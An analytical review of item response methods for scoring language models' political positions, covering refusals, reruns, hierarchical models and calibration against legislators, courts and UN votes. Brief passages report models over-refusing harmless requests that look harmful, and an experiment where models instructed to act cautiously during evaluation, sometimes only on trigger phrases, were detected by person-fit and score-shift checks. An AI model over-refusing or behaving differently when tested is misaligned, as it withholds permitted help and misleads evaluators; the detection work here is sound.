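Stage one uses the two-parameter logistic model with refusal in place of agreement, so θ is a language model's inclination to refuse. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which could produce negative probabilities. It should be a plus sign.) The most discriminating statement was that the government should put opportunities for economic growth before economic equality, and the reverse statement was also in the top four. Language models that refused to judge these statements tended to refuse the others too.

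Stage two fits the generalized partial credit model to the remaining answers. In this stage, θ represents political position from left to right. The two most informative statements were that everyone should have access to state-funded healthcare and that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good.

Wachter and colleagues report an R² of 0.864 for stage one and 0.896 for stage two. These good fits are unsurprising because the models differ so much. Going by the refusal rates in the table, model identity alone accounts for about 60% of the variance in whether a reply was a refusal.

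Before fitting stage two, Wachter and colleagues reversed the scoring of 53 statements they considered left-leaning. Two of their choices look like mistakes. They reversed a statement that migrants should be grateful for being allowed to stay, which sounds more conservative than progressive, and did not reverse one that the government should make sure everyone has similar economic opportunities. In a sum score, such mistakes would count some left-wing answers as right-wing. An item response model can correct them by giving the item a negative discrimination, and the axis of the published plot does run from −10 to +10. However, the researchers read an item's political direction from the sign of its difficulty, which only marks a location on the scale.

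### Does refusing mean having no position?

Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models, particularly ChatGPT, are far less ideological than earlier studies reported. ChatGPT 3.5's refusal rate supports this for open questions about politics, because about 93% of its replies took no clear side. The model could still have a political leaning that appears in other tasks.

"Prefer not to answer" probably covers more than refusals. The researchers left out a neutral category because they thought it would make answers on polarizing topics harder to interpret, so a reply that weighed both sides was most likely put in the same category as "I can't comment on that", even though it might have favoured one side. The paper does not report how often Mistral's sorting matched that of human readers.

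Models may also refuse political questions for reasons that have little to do with politics. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and found a distinct trait they call refusal strictness. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Scores on two of the harmful-request benchmarks had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with willingness to answer the harmless requests. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. None of the eight benchmarks measured ideology, but if refusal strictness also affects responses to political questions, a refusal reflects a model's caution rather than its political position.

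A small amount of training and a partisan system prompt cut ChatGPT's refusal rate from 92.55% to below 2%. The tuned variants' answers don't reveal the position behind the original refusals, because the training and the prompt supplied a new one.

Refusals can be political if they are one-sided, which an overall refusal rate can't show. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, argue that placing a model at a single point hides the range of views it will express, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. Wachter and colleagues' questionnaire would suit a test for one-sided refusals because it contains several pairs of opposite statements. If a model agreed that equality should come before growth but declined to judge whether growth should come before equality, its refusals would favour the left.

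One-sided refusals also distort stage two, which treats them as missing answers. Suppose a model, if forced to choose, would give 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing answers to 100 statements. When free to refuse, it refuses to give 66 of the left-wing answers and 24 of the right-wing ones. That leaves four left-wing answers and six right-wing ones, so the model appears to lean right. Stage two estimates a model's position without bias only if, among models with the same position, refusing an item is unrelated to the answer the model would otherwise have given.

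A model that estimates both traits together and lets them correlate can partly correct for this. But it has to estimate the correlation from differences between language models, and six are too few.

### What eight answers can show

Even if ChatGPT answers only eight statements per run, an item response model can in principle place it on the same scale as the other models, but the estimate is imprecise. If every item had a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty equal to ChatGPT's position, each answer would add 1.5² / 4 = 0.56 to the total information. The standard error would then be 0.47 with eight answers and 0.13 with all 105.

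The real standard error is probably larger, because the statements that models are least likely to refuse may be weak measures of ideology. According to the published plot of difficulties, these statements include the claims that people are usually poor because of laziness and that the state should ensure healthcare for children. Respondents with quite different politics could answer them the same way.

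Repeating the questionnaire helps only if different statements get an answer each time. Over 105 runs, ChatGPT gave about 820 answers. The average refusal rate is the same whether these answers were spread over the whole questionnaire, with about eight per statement, or all came from the same eight statements. In the second case, the other 97 statements would contribute nothing to the estimate of ChatGPT's position, however many runs the researchers added.

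### How the tuned models set the scale

The second argument for the conclusion is that the untuned models scored between their left-tuned and right-tuned variants in stage two. Wachter and colleagues describe the untuned LLaMA's output as balanced overall. They acknowledge that their tool measures bias relative to the tuned models and that the choice of these models strongly affects the result.

Almost any model would land between two variants instructed to be partisan. Suppose we could place one family of models on a scale from −10 to +10, where zero is the centre of public opinion. The left-tuned variant is at −8, the right-tuned one at +8 and the untuned model at −3. Their mean is −1 and their SD is 6.7. If we rescale the positions to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the untuned model gets (−3 + 1) / 6.7 = −0.3, which looks nearly neutral. With milder variants at −5 and +5, the same model would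 get −0.5. Neither figure shows that the model is three points left of the centre of public opinion.

There is also no reason to expect the two variants to be equally far from the centre. The left-tuned LLaMA was trained on 16 examples and the right-tuned one on 33, and most of the ideological shift in both families came from the system prompts. The ends of the scale therefore mostly reflect how a language model writes when told to sound progressive or conservative.

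The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. When asked open questions, ChatGPT 3.5 usually avoided taking a side, and LLaMA 3.2 1B did so about half the time. Researchers who force an answer are measuring something different from those who ask open questions, so both kinds of result can be correct.

### Why 630 rows are not 630 respondents

Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a sample should have at least five respondents per item, or 525 for 105 items. They met it by running each of the six models 105 times, for 630 rows of data. But the rule applies to separate respondents, and they had only six. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to a fixed model can reduce noise but don't create new independent respondents.

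Difficulty and discrimination describe how answers change between positions. Rerunning a model gives a better estimate of how often it agrees with a statement but adds no new position. After 105 runs, the researchers have quite precise estimates of six points on each item's curve but no data on the rest.

Treating reruns as respondents makes standard errors far too small. Suppose the six refusal rates in the table above all referred to one statement. Their average is 27.6%. If the 630 replies came from 630 different models, the standard error of that average would be

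√(0.276 × 0.724 / 630) = 1.8 percentage points

But if we want to know how often language models in general refuse the statement, and treat these six as a sample of them, the standard error depends on the spread between the models. The six rates have an SD of 37.9 points, so it is

37.9 / √6 = 15.5 percentage points

This is nearly nine times as large. Further reruns would push the first figure towards zero and leave the second almost unchanged.

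Reruns can also inflate discriminations. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0, and a model at −1 always disagrees with it while a model at +1 always agrees. The table shows the likelihood of these answers for three values of the discrimination.

| Discrimination | Likelihood, one run of each model | Likelihood, 105 runs of each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.000000000003 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
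| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The likelihood keeps rising as the discrimination increases, so the discrimination has no finite estimate. With one run of each model, a discrimination of 2 fits almost as well as 10, and a prior could easily keep the estimate moderate. With 105 runs, a discrimination of 2 seems practically impossible, although the evidence still comes from two models.

This may have happened in stage one, where the axis of the discrimination plot runs to 30. At that value, the probability of refusing would rise from 5% to 95% within 0.2 units of the scale. Estimates this large also affect the scores, because each answer's weight is proportional to its item's discrimination, so an item with a discrimination of 30 counts as much as 20 items at 1.5.

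### A hierarchical model as a remedy

A hierarchical model describes data at several levels, in this case runs within language models and language models within a population. Each language model gets one position, however many times it answers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this for AI benchmarks by counting the correct answers across repeated trials for each model and item. In Wachter and colleagues' data, the entry for one model and one statement would be, for example, 60 refusals in 105 runs.

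Counts alone don't solve the problem, because the model still treats 105 runs as 105 independent pieces of evidence about the item's curve. Suppose the curve predicts a refusal rate of 40%, or 42 refusals. The SD from chance is √(105 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 5, so 60 refusals are more than three SDs too many, and the fitting procedure will distort the item's curve to get closer to them. A better explanation might be that this model is unusually cautious about this topic. We can allow for that with an extra term:

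P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(θ − b) + u)))

Here u is a separate deviation for each combination of model and item, with an average of zero and a spread estimated from the data. It is the model × item component from generalizability theory. Including u in the formula prevents reruns from making a curve look certain when the data come from only six models.

A hierarchical model can also treat the items as a population. If most discriminations are near 1.5, an estimate of 5 for one item is more likely to be partly luck. Suppose the discriminations have a mean of 1.5 and an SD of 0.5, and this item's own estimate of 5 has a standard error of 2. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives

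(5 / 2² + 1.5 / 0.5²) / (1 / 2² + 1 / 0.5²) = 1.7

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) fitted a hierarchical two-parameter model to students' answers to hundreds of exam questions in dozens of classes. The researchers also ran posterior predictive checks, which simulate new answers from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. In a political study, such a check could show whether the simulated answers differ as much between language models as the real answers do.

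For Wachter and colleagues' data, a hierarchical model would mainly give more realistic standard errors. It would still have to estimate the spread between models from only six, which are not fully independent because models in the same family share a starting point.

### How many models are enough?

The minimum sample size depends on what the researchers want to estimate and how the models are distributed. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues studied this in a simulation with 18,000 conditions (*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, July 2026). They took realistic item properties and model abilities from six AI benchmarks, generated artificial answers, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values.

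The classical methods were sometimes impossible to run on very large benchmarks. The faster methods could run on them, but their estimates of item properties and model rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

Political questionnaires are short, so computing time should rarely be an obstacle. A more likely problem is that the set of models is small and far from normally distributed. Wachter and colleagues' six models form three groups by design: left-tuned, right-tuned and untuned. A more typical collection of commercial models would also be far from normally distributed, because most would be left-wing, with perhaps a few exceptions.

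Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used far more models to check how stable item properties are. They split their collection of up to 192 models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Some decline is normal, because the highest estimates in any sample tend to be high partly by chance, but this decline was very large.

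Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then added priors that make extreme discriminations and difficulties less likely, and the figures rose to 68% and 76%. They recommend priors as standard practice for collections of this size.

Nearly 100 models per half were not enough to identify the best items without priors, so six models are certainly too few. The statements on healthcare and the free market that Wachter and colleagues single out may be good items, but another set of models could easily produce a different list. A researcher who wants to shorten the questionnaire should first check the chosen items on models whose answers were not used to choose them.

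### Using answer probabilities

Researchers can read the probability of each answer from an open model without repeated sampling. In their November 2026 paper, Takayama and Shimizu fit the two-parameter item response model to such probabilities. They use knowledge tests, where the response is the probability of the correct option. For a political item, it could be the probability of agreeing.

Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.7. One sampled answer is recorded as 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The probability itself is recorded as 0.7, with no sampling noise. If Q is the recorded value and P is the probability predicted by the item response model, each answer adds

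Q × log P + (1 − Q) × log(1 − P)

to the total that the fitting procedure maximizes. When Q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary log-likelihood, so the same analysis can include models that provide probabilities and models that provide only answers.

In simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with ordinary answers made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding 100 more models with ordinary answers. But adding a few models with ordinary answers to a set of models with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise responses the same weight.

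The error in the item estimates fell with the square root of the number of distinct models. Takayama and Shimizu calculate these errors by treating all responses from one model as a single cluster, so reruns do not count as independent respondents. The method still assumes that different models are independent, which may not hold for versions of the same model.

Combining probabilities with ordinary answers can introduce bias. Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to two public collections of results on the MMLU knowledge test, with 6,544 models in total. For the 22 models in both collections, ability estimates tended to be higher in the collection with ordinary answers. That collection used a temperature of zero, so a model that put 60% on the correct option would normally score 1 there and 0.6 in the other. When the researchers replaced each set of probabilities with the most probable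 option, the average results became much closer. Political scores could have the same bias.

Using answer probabilities wouldn't have solved the main problems with Wachter and colleagues' data. Their 105 runs already measure each model's answer rates to within about five percentage points, and there would still be only six models. Reading only the probabilities of the four agreement options would also have hidden the refusals that stage one measures. The method can't be used with services that don't disclose probabilities, and it doesn't suit models that reason at length before they answer.

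### What 192 models make possible

The August 2026 study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response models to a larger and more varied dataset. It collected one answer from each model to each of 5,067 items from the eight safety benchmarks, at a temperature of zero. It added respondents by including different models rather than by rerunning the same ones.

The researchers had complete data for 134 models, enough to test how many traits the benchmarks measure. A single trait explained 47% of the variance in the models' results across benchmarks, and three explained 77%. The three traits were refusal strictness, truthfulness and the handling of requests that are harmful in context. An average over all eight benchmarks would therefore hide important differences, just as one left-right score can hide opposite positions on economic and social questions.

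The researchers also built a 25-item test for each trait and tried it on models they had not used to choose the items. The short tests ranked these models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of 25 items gave correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped a lot with truthfulness and only slightly with the other two traits. For a political study, a shorter questionnaire would free up part of the budget for more wordings or languages.

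A large pool also shows which patterns of answers are normal, and this helps to detect a model that behaves differently during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some received this instruction for every item, some only for one category of harm, and some only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers then compared two checks:

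- **Person fit** measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a model at its estimated position. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, it caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious on only some items. It caught just 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary models with a stricter position.
- **Position shift** compares the new estimate with an earlier one for the same model. With a 40-item test, it caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout.

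Together the two checks detected at least 94% of each kind. In a political questionnaire, person fit might reveal a model that avoids taking sides only on abortion, but detecting a general move towards the centre would require comparing the model's score with an earlier one.

Individual answers can also reveal whether a company has replaced the model behind a name. The 134 models form 8,911 pairs, and a 40-item test could distinguish the models in all but 41 pairs on at least one benchmark. The models in those 41 pairs had very similar scores but still gave different answers to a median of 1,052 items.

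To test this, the researchers collected new answers to 500 items from 16 online services and matched each service to the known model with the most similar answers. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two other services appeared to run the same model, and the method rightly did not separate them.

For someone who tracks a chatbot's politics over time, comparing individual answers would be a useful addition to the score. If the economic score stays at −5 but far more answers change than between two runs on the same day, the company has probably changed the model or its instructions. If the answers match, the chatbot still behaves the same way on those items, though the underlying model may be different.

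## Placing models on one scale with legislators, states and voters

Researchers can place language models on the same political scale as people by giving them items that legislators, judges, states or voters have already answered, then seeing whose answers each model's answers resemble. The human answers provide a political centre, which a scale built only from models' answers lacks.

### How human votes calibrate the items

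Suppose three bills each have a discrimination of 2, estimated from legislators' votes, and difficulties of −1, 0 and +1. A language model votes for the first two and against the third. The expected number of yes votes is two at a position of about +0.55, so we place the model there, slightly to the right of a legislator who is undecided on the second bill.

Researchers can estimate the items' properties from people's answers alone and then hold those properties fixed. *What Societies Are Polarized About* scored more than two million survey respondents this way. Researchers can also analyse people and models together. The models' answers then help determine what each item measures, and their influence grows with their share of the respondents.

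### Forty-three models in three roles

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 43 models with members of the US House of Representatives, Supreme Court judges and American voters. They told each model to pretend to belong to one of these groups and gave it the items that the real group had answered.

| Comparison group | Items | Method | Where the models landed |
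|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 floor votes | W-NOMINATE | Mostly between the parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases | One-dimensional item response model | All to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| 60,000 voters surveyed in 2022 | 46 policy questions | Principal component analysis | All on the Democratic side |

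Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between respondents. Here, that sum accounted for 32% of the variation in the answers. On this scale, GPT-4o and several other models scored further left than the average voter who identifies as a strong Democrat.

The order of the models also depended on the comparison. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models on the congressional scale and one of the most liberal on the voter scale. Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. The three comparisons used different items, roles and statistical methods, so we can't tell which of these caused the reversals. But a statement such as "GLM 5 Turbo is conservative for a language model" is not true in general.

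Random sampling explains little of this, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and repeated answers agreed closely, with a median kappa above 0.95. Agreement was lower when they reworded the voter prompt or dropped the instruction to pretend. Kappa with the original answers then averaged about 0.7 among the 33 models that took a stance on most questions. For a model that supports half the proposals and opposes half, a kappa of 0.7 means about seven of the 46 answers changed. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the verb in the prompt. That seems too strong for individual answers, although the overall leanings may well have survived.

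Llama 3.2 1B was among the most liberal models on both the congressional and the judicial scale. It was also the only model whose answers were not largely consistent when the researchers shuffled the answer options, so its extreme position may have little to do with the content of the bills and cases.

The court scale may also partly reflect how models differ from each other instead of how justices do. At most nine justices voted on any case, but up to 40 models answered it, and 305 of the 1,749 cases have no recorded votes by individual justices. Justices Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg fix which end of the scale is conservative, but the models supply most of the answers that determine each case's discrimination.

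### How W-NOMINATE differs from an item response model

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the NOMINATE family of methods for votes in Congress. W-NOMINATE starts from the same theory as the item response model for roll calls, in which legislators prefer the closer of two policies, but it makes different assumptions about distance:

satisfaction = β × exp(−w² × distance² / 2) + noise

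Here β sets how strongly policy counts relative to noise, and w is the weight of the dimension. Satisfaction follows a bell curve, so it levels off far from the legislator's ideal point. With β and w both at 1, policies at distances of 1 and 2 give satisfactions of 0.61 and 0.14, a gap of 0.47. At distances of 4 and 5 the gap is only about 0.0003, so the legislator hardly cares which policy wins. In the item response model, satisfaction falls with the squared distance, so the gap grows from 3 for the first pair of distances to 9 for the second.

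W-NOMINATE keeps every position between −1 and +1, or within a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. An item response model has no such limits and usually relies on a prior to keep extreme positions finite. The two methods rank most legislators similarly. They are more likely to disagree about respondents at the extremes, which matters if a language model votes unlike any legislator.

The congressional analysis used two dimensions. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the second as civil rights and social justice, and conclude that most models are more liberal on it than most Democrats. That conclusion is doubtful because they describe the positive end as conservative but place most models "well above" the Republicans, which would make the models more conservative. The dimension's meaning is also uncertain. According to *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023),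 researchers have interpreted the second dimension of the related DW-NOMINATE scores in recent Congresses as a divide between supporters and opponents of the political establishment.

### Are models as inconsistent as voters?

A moderate total can come from moderate answers or from strong answers that cancel out. To distinguish the two, the researchers coded each of the 46 survey answers as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then calculated the variance within each respondent. If a share p of the answers is on one side, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the answers are on one side and 1 when they split evenly.

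The median voter had a variance of 0.79, equivalent to 73% of answers on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models 0.60, both equivalent to about 81%. The models were more consistent than the median voter and about as consistent as strong partisans.

The models still departed from their usual side on particular issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's. Most of the strong positions on this survey were therefore on the left, and few were offset by strong positions on the right.

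The study's second measure of inconsistency is less convincing. It treats a small standard error for a respondent's position in a two-parameter item response model as a sign of inconsistent answers. But the standard error depends mainly on where the respondent is relative to the items' difficulties. Respondents close to most items' difficulties get small standard errors even if their answers are perfectly consistent.

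The models looked less consistent on bills and court cases, where the researchers recorded whether each vote matched the majority of Republicans or of Democrats. The median variance was 0.66 for bills, equivalent to a split of 79 to 21, and 0.99 for cases, or 55 to 45. The median was 0.19 for members of Congress and 0.30 for justices, but the researchers measured these against the person's own party, so the comparison is not exact. A model given a short description of a case may also fail to identify the conservative outcome.

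### Four models at the United Nations

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) added four models to the voting record of the UN General Assembly. Each model received the text of 5,555 resolutions that states had disagreed on, adopted between 1946 and 2025, and answered "support", "abstain" or "oppose" to each. Chupilkin instructed the models not to assume that they represented any country.

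The statistical model is essentially the graded response model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Each resolution has a discrimination and two cutpoints that separate the three answers. Each state or language model has a position for every annual session, and the method assumes that positions change gradually. Resolutions that return in later sessions link the scale across sessions. States and language models with high positions are close to the United States. The language models contributed only 22,220 of the 863,623 answers, so states largely determined what the scale measures.

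The table compares two ways of finding which permanent member of the Security Council was closest in 2001–2025. The column for the remaining 3,451 resolutions is calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Support, all resolutions | Support where the US opposed and China and Russia supported (2,104) | Support, the other 3,451 | Closest by raw agreement | Closest by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
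| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.1% | China | Russia |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | 91.6% | China | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | 85.5% | China | Russia |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | 38.9% | France | France |

Raw agreement scores each pair of answers 1 if they match, 0.75 if only one side abstains and 0 if one supports and the other opposes, then averages the scores with every resolution weighted equally. China supports 84.8% of the resolutions, so any language model that supports nearly everything will often agree with China. The latent model gives more weight to resolutions that separate states along the main dimension.

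A language model can agree with one country on more votes but have an estimated position closer to another's. In a hypothetical set of ten resolutions, eight have a discrimination near zero. The model and China support all eight, while Russia supports four and opposes four. On the other two, which discriminate sharply, the model votes with Russia and against China. The model therefore agrees with China on eight resolutions and with Russia on six, but its estimated position is nearly the same as Russia's because it depends almost entirely on the last two.

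The two measures answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Chupilkin points out that being close to Russia on one dimension doesn't mean sharing its views on Ukraine or human rights. His main result held when he repeated the analysis with an older dataset and a different estimation procedure.

Each model gave only one answer per resolution, at a temperature of 1 where the provider allowed a choice, so we don't know how many answers would change in a second run. The published 90% intervals allow for random variation in individual answers, but not for a shift caused by the single English prompt. Some historical estimates are also unstable. For DeepSeek, separate runs of the estimation procedure did not agree closely enough in 15 of 79 sessions, mostly early ones. A model's position for 1950 describes how a current system reads an old text rather than a historical position.

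### How saying yes can look like moderation

A respondent who says yes to everything can land at the centre of an item response scale. This follows from the model's formula and is not a finding of either study. For example, two bills could each have a difficulty of 0, with yes as the right-wing vote on the first (discrimination +2) and the left-wing vote on the second (discrimination −2). Voting yes on both would then place the respondent at the centre.

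| Position θ | P(yes), first bill | P(yes), second bill | Likelihood of two yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 88% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| +1 | 88% | 12% | 0.10 |

The likelihood is highest at zero, so the item response model scores the respondent as a moderate. It would do the same for a respondent who always says no.

If a set of bills is unbalanced, a respondent's estimated position depends on the mix of bills. For example, a respondent who always votes yes is placed at −0.42 if yes is the left-wing vote on 70 of 100 bills, and at +0.42 if it is the left-wing vote on 30.

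Checking whether the pattern of answers fits the estimated position helps only if some items are extreme. In the example above, a true moderate would vote yes on both bills a quarter of the time, so that pattern doesn't look unusual. If each bill were so extreme that a moderate supported it only 5% of the time, a moderate would vote yes on both only about 0.25% of the time, and the same pattern would reveal the problem.

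Aldahoul and colleagues tested a version of Mistral Nemo without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. It answered "support" to every survey question when that option came first and "oppose" to every question when the order was reversed, so they excluded the model.

The UN results may contain a weaker form of the same problem. GPT-5's support is only two percentage points lower on resolutions that the US opposed and China and Russia supported than on the rest. The gap is three points for DeepSeek and 20 for Claude Sonnet. GPT-5's position near Russia and DeepSeek's near France could therefore partly reflect how readily each model says yes or no to UN resolutions in general. This split is crude, though, and the item response model uses much more detail. A better test would be to rewrite a sample of the resolutions to call for the opposite and check whether the models reverse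 their votes.

### Parliamentary motions in three countries

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. Experts had already rated most of the parties on economic left and right and on cultural issues. Chen and colleagues predicted those ratings from the parties' votes using partial least squares, a form of regression, rather than an item response model. They then applied the same formula to the models' votes.

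When the researchers left out one party at a time, the votes still predicted between 81% and 97% of the variance in the expert ratings. The models scored as centre-left on the economy in all three countries. They also agreed most often with left-wing parties, which supports the general direction of this result.

The exact positions are less certain because the formula has only been checked on parties. It places respondents further from the average party the more their votes resemble those of one side, so a model whose votes have little to do with the usual party divisions ends up near the centre. In the Netherlands, the progressive parties closest to the models on economics scored about 1 to 2 on the cultural scale, while the models scored about 5 to 6. The models may be more traditional than those parties, or their votes may not follow the Dutch cultural divide closely.

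### What a correlation of 0.98 validates

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, used an item response model with more than one dimension. With two dimensions, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁α₁ + θ₂α₂ − β)))

Each respondent has two positions, θ₁ and θ₂, and each item has a discrimination on each dimension, α₁ and α₂. The answers don't determine the direction of the axes. For example, a respondent at (1, 0) and an item with discriminations (2, 0) give 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Rotating both by 90 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (0, 2), which still give 2. Fixing the positions of a liberal and a conservative politician settled the first axis, but the second remained unstable until Kabir also fixed the position of a third politician.

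Kabir applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 126 political statements and nine combinations of assigned political role and supporting arguments. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, while Gemma mostly complied. Kabir argues that such refusals can come from a lack of internal political concepts as well as from safety training. As evidence, Kabir reports that disabling 71 politically relevant features in Gemma made it refuse more often, but acknowledges that this may also have damaged other abilities.

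Kabir's project page, *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, reports a correlation of 0.98 with DW-NOMINATE on the main dimension. DW-NOMINATE is a version of NOMINATE that puts members of different Congresses on one scale. The correlation shows that the software can recover the main left-right order of legislators from their votes, which is a useful check on the code.

A high correlation with legislators' positions is a less demanding check than it sounds, because the two US parties are so far apart. If the parties' averages are −0.45 and +0.45, and members differ from their party's average with an SD of 0.15, a measure that recorded only each member's party would correlate at 0.95 with the true positions.

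The correlation also provides no evidence about the 126 statements or the language models' positions on them, because legislators never answered those statements. Kabir uses a factor analysis to support the choice of one main dimension. The first factor explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's answers before rotation. But eight factors explained all of the variance, as we would expect from only nine rows of data, one for each combination. Those rows differed largely because Kabir had told the model to be liberal or conservative, so the first factor may mainly reflect the model following that instruction.

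### When people and models read an item differently

Measurement invariance means that items relate to the latent scale in the same way in every group. A person and a language model at the same position on the scale should have the same probability of giving any particular answer. In a two-parameter item response model, this requires each item to have the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups.

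An item that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that respondents at the same position answer it differently depending on their group. A difference in the groups' average answers is not enough to show DIF, because the groups may have different positions.

The statement "I pay too much tax" might have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 among people, so a person at +1 on the left-right scale would agree with a probability of 88%. A language model pays no tax, so an equally right-wing model may still disagree. If the item's difficulty among models is +3, a model at +1 agrees with a probability of only 2%. If that model is scored with the human values, its literal answer counts as a left-wing opinion.

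A few such items can noticeably distort a short questionnaire. Suppose all ten items have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, and a model whose true position is +0.5 always disagrees with two of them because of how it reads them. It then agrees with 5.8 items on average instead of 7.3, and its estimated position falls to about +0.17.

A roll-call vote can also mean something different for a model than for a state. In 2020, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, while all four models Chupilkin tested voted in favour. The resolution combines a widely shared principle with disputed provisions on trade, finance and technology transfer. A government votes on the whole package and its diplomatic consequences, while a model told to judge the content may mainly be endorsing the principle. If so, its yes vote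 is weaker evidence of its position on US foreign policy than a state's would be.

Analysing language models and people together gives each item one set of properties for everyone, so it does not remove differential item functioning (DIF). If people far outnumber models, those properties will be close to the ones estimated from people alone.

### Should language models take human tests?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that a score from a human test does not show that a model has the human trait. They compare the score to the number a heart-rate monitor may display on a robot arm, which has no pulse. Researchers chose and calibrated a human test's items using answers from a particular population, so nobody knows what a model's score means until someone has checked the items again for models. Sühr and colleagues also argue that average scores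 in the human range prove little. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that always picks the same option scores near the middle, as many people do.

One example is the personality item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained 6% of the variance.

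That comparison is weaker than the general argument. The GPT-4 figure comes from 100 reruns of one model at a temperature of 1, and 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped because their answers never varied. An item can have a low loading across reruns of one model even if it separates different models well. Sühr and colleagues themselves call treating one model as a population disputable. A stronger test would compare people with a large, varied set of models, which is hard with the small samples common in political studies.

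One reply is that a test can rank models usefully even if nobody knows which trait it measures. Sühr and colleagues cite Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because the order of models often stays the same on new versions of a test. They accept this argument for models trained on the same data but deny that it supports comparisons between models and people. The argument is weaker for political scores than for image recognition, because the order of models can change with the language or the assigned role.

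Another reply is to define ideology only by the positions a model expresses, as Aldahoul and colleagues do. Political scientists do much the same with legislators, since they can observe votes but not convictions. This answers the heart-rate objection because a model gives answers even if it has no beliefs behind them.

Placing models and people on one scale still requires measurement invariance, which means that the items measure ideology in the same way for both. A model's answers are enough to show that it supported 40 of 46 proposals, but saying that it is further left than the average strong Democrat also requires assuming invariance. The comparison with Democrats is more interesting, but none of these studies provides item-by-item evidence for that assumption.

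### Anchor items

Anchor items appear in two versions of a questionnaire, and researchers assume they work the same way in both. They are necessary because each separate analysis has its own zero and unit. Without them, even the direction can be ambiguous. *What Societies Are Polarized About* found that when a survey wave shares no items with the others, the statistical model can fit it about equally well with left and right reversed.

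Suppose researchers analyse an English and a French questionnaire separately. Three anchor items have difficulties of −1.0, 0.0 and +1.0 in English and −0.6, +0.4 and +1.4 in French. French values are 0.4 higher throughout, so a model at +0.9 on the French scale is at +0.5 on the English one. Another item has a difficulty of 0.5 in English and 2.0 in French. After subtracting 0.4, its French difficulty is 1.6, which is still 1.1 higher than in English. If that gap is larger than the estimation error, the item shows DIF. (If the anchors were also more spread out in one language, the researchers would have to rescale the unit too.)

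The same method links an old questionnaire to a revised one. The correction has some error, because anchors rarely all shift by the same amount. If the shifts of ten anchors have an SD of 0.5, the standard error of the correction is 0.5 / √10 = 0.16. The error moves every model's score on the new version in the same direction, so rerunning the models doesn't reduce it.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how well item properties are preserved in translation. They gave maths problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in seven to about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They then fitted a separate item response model for each language.

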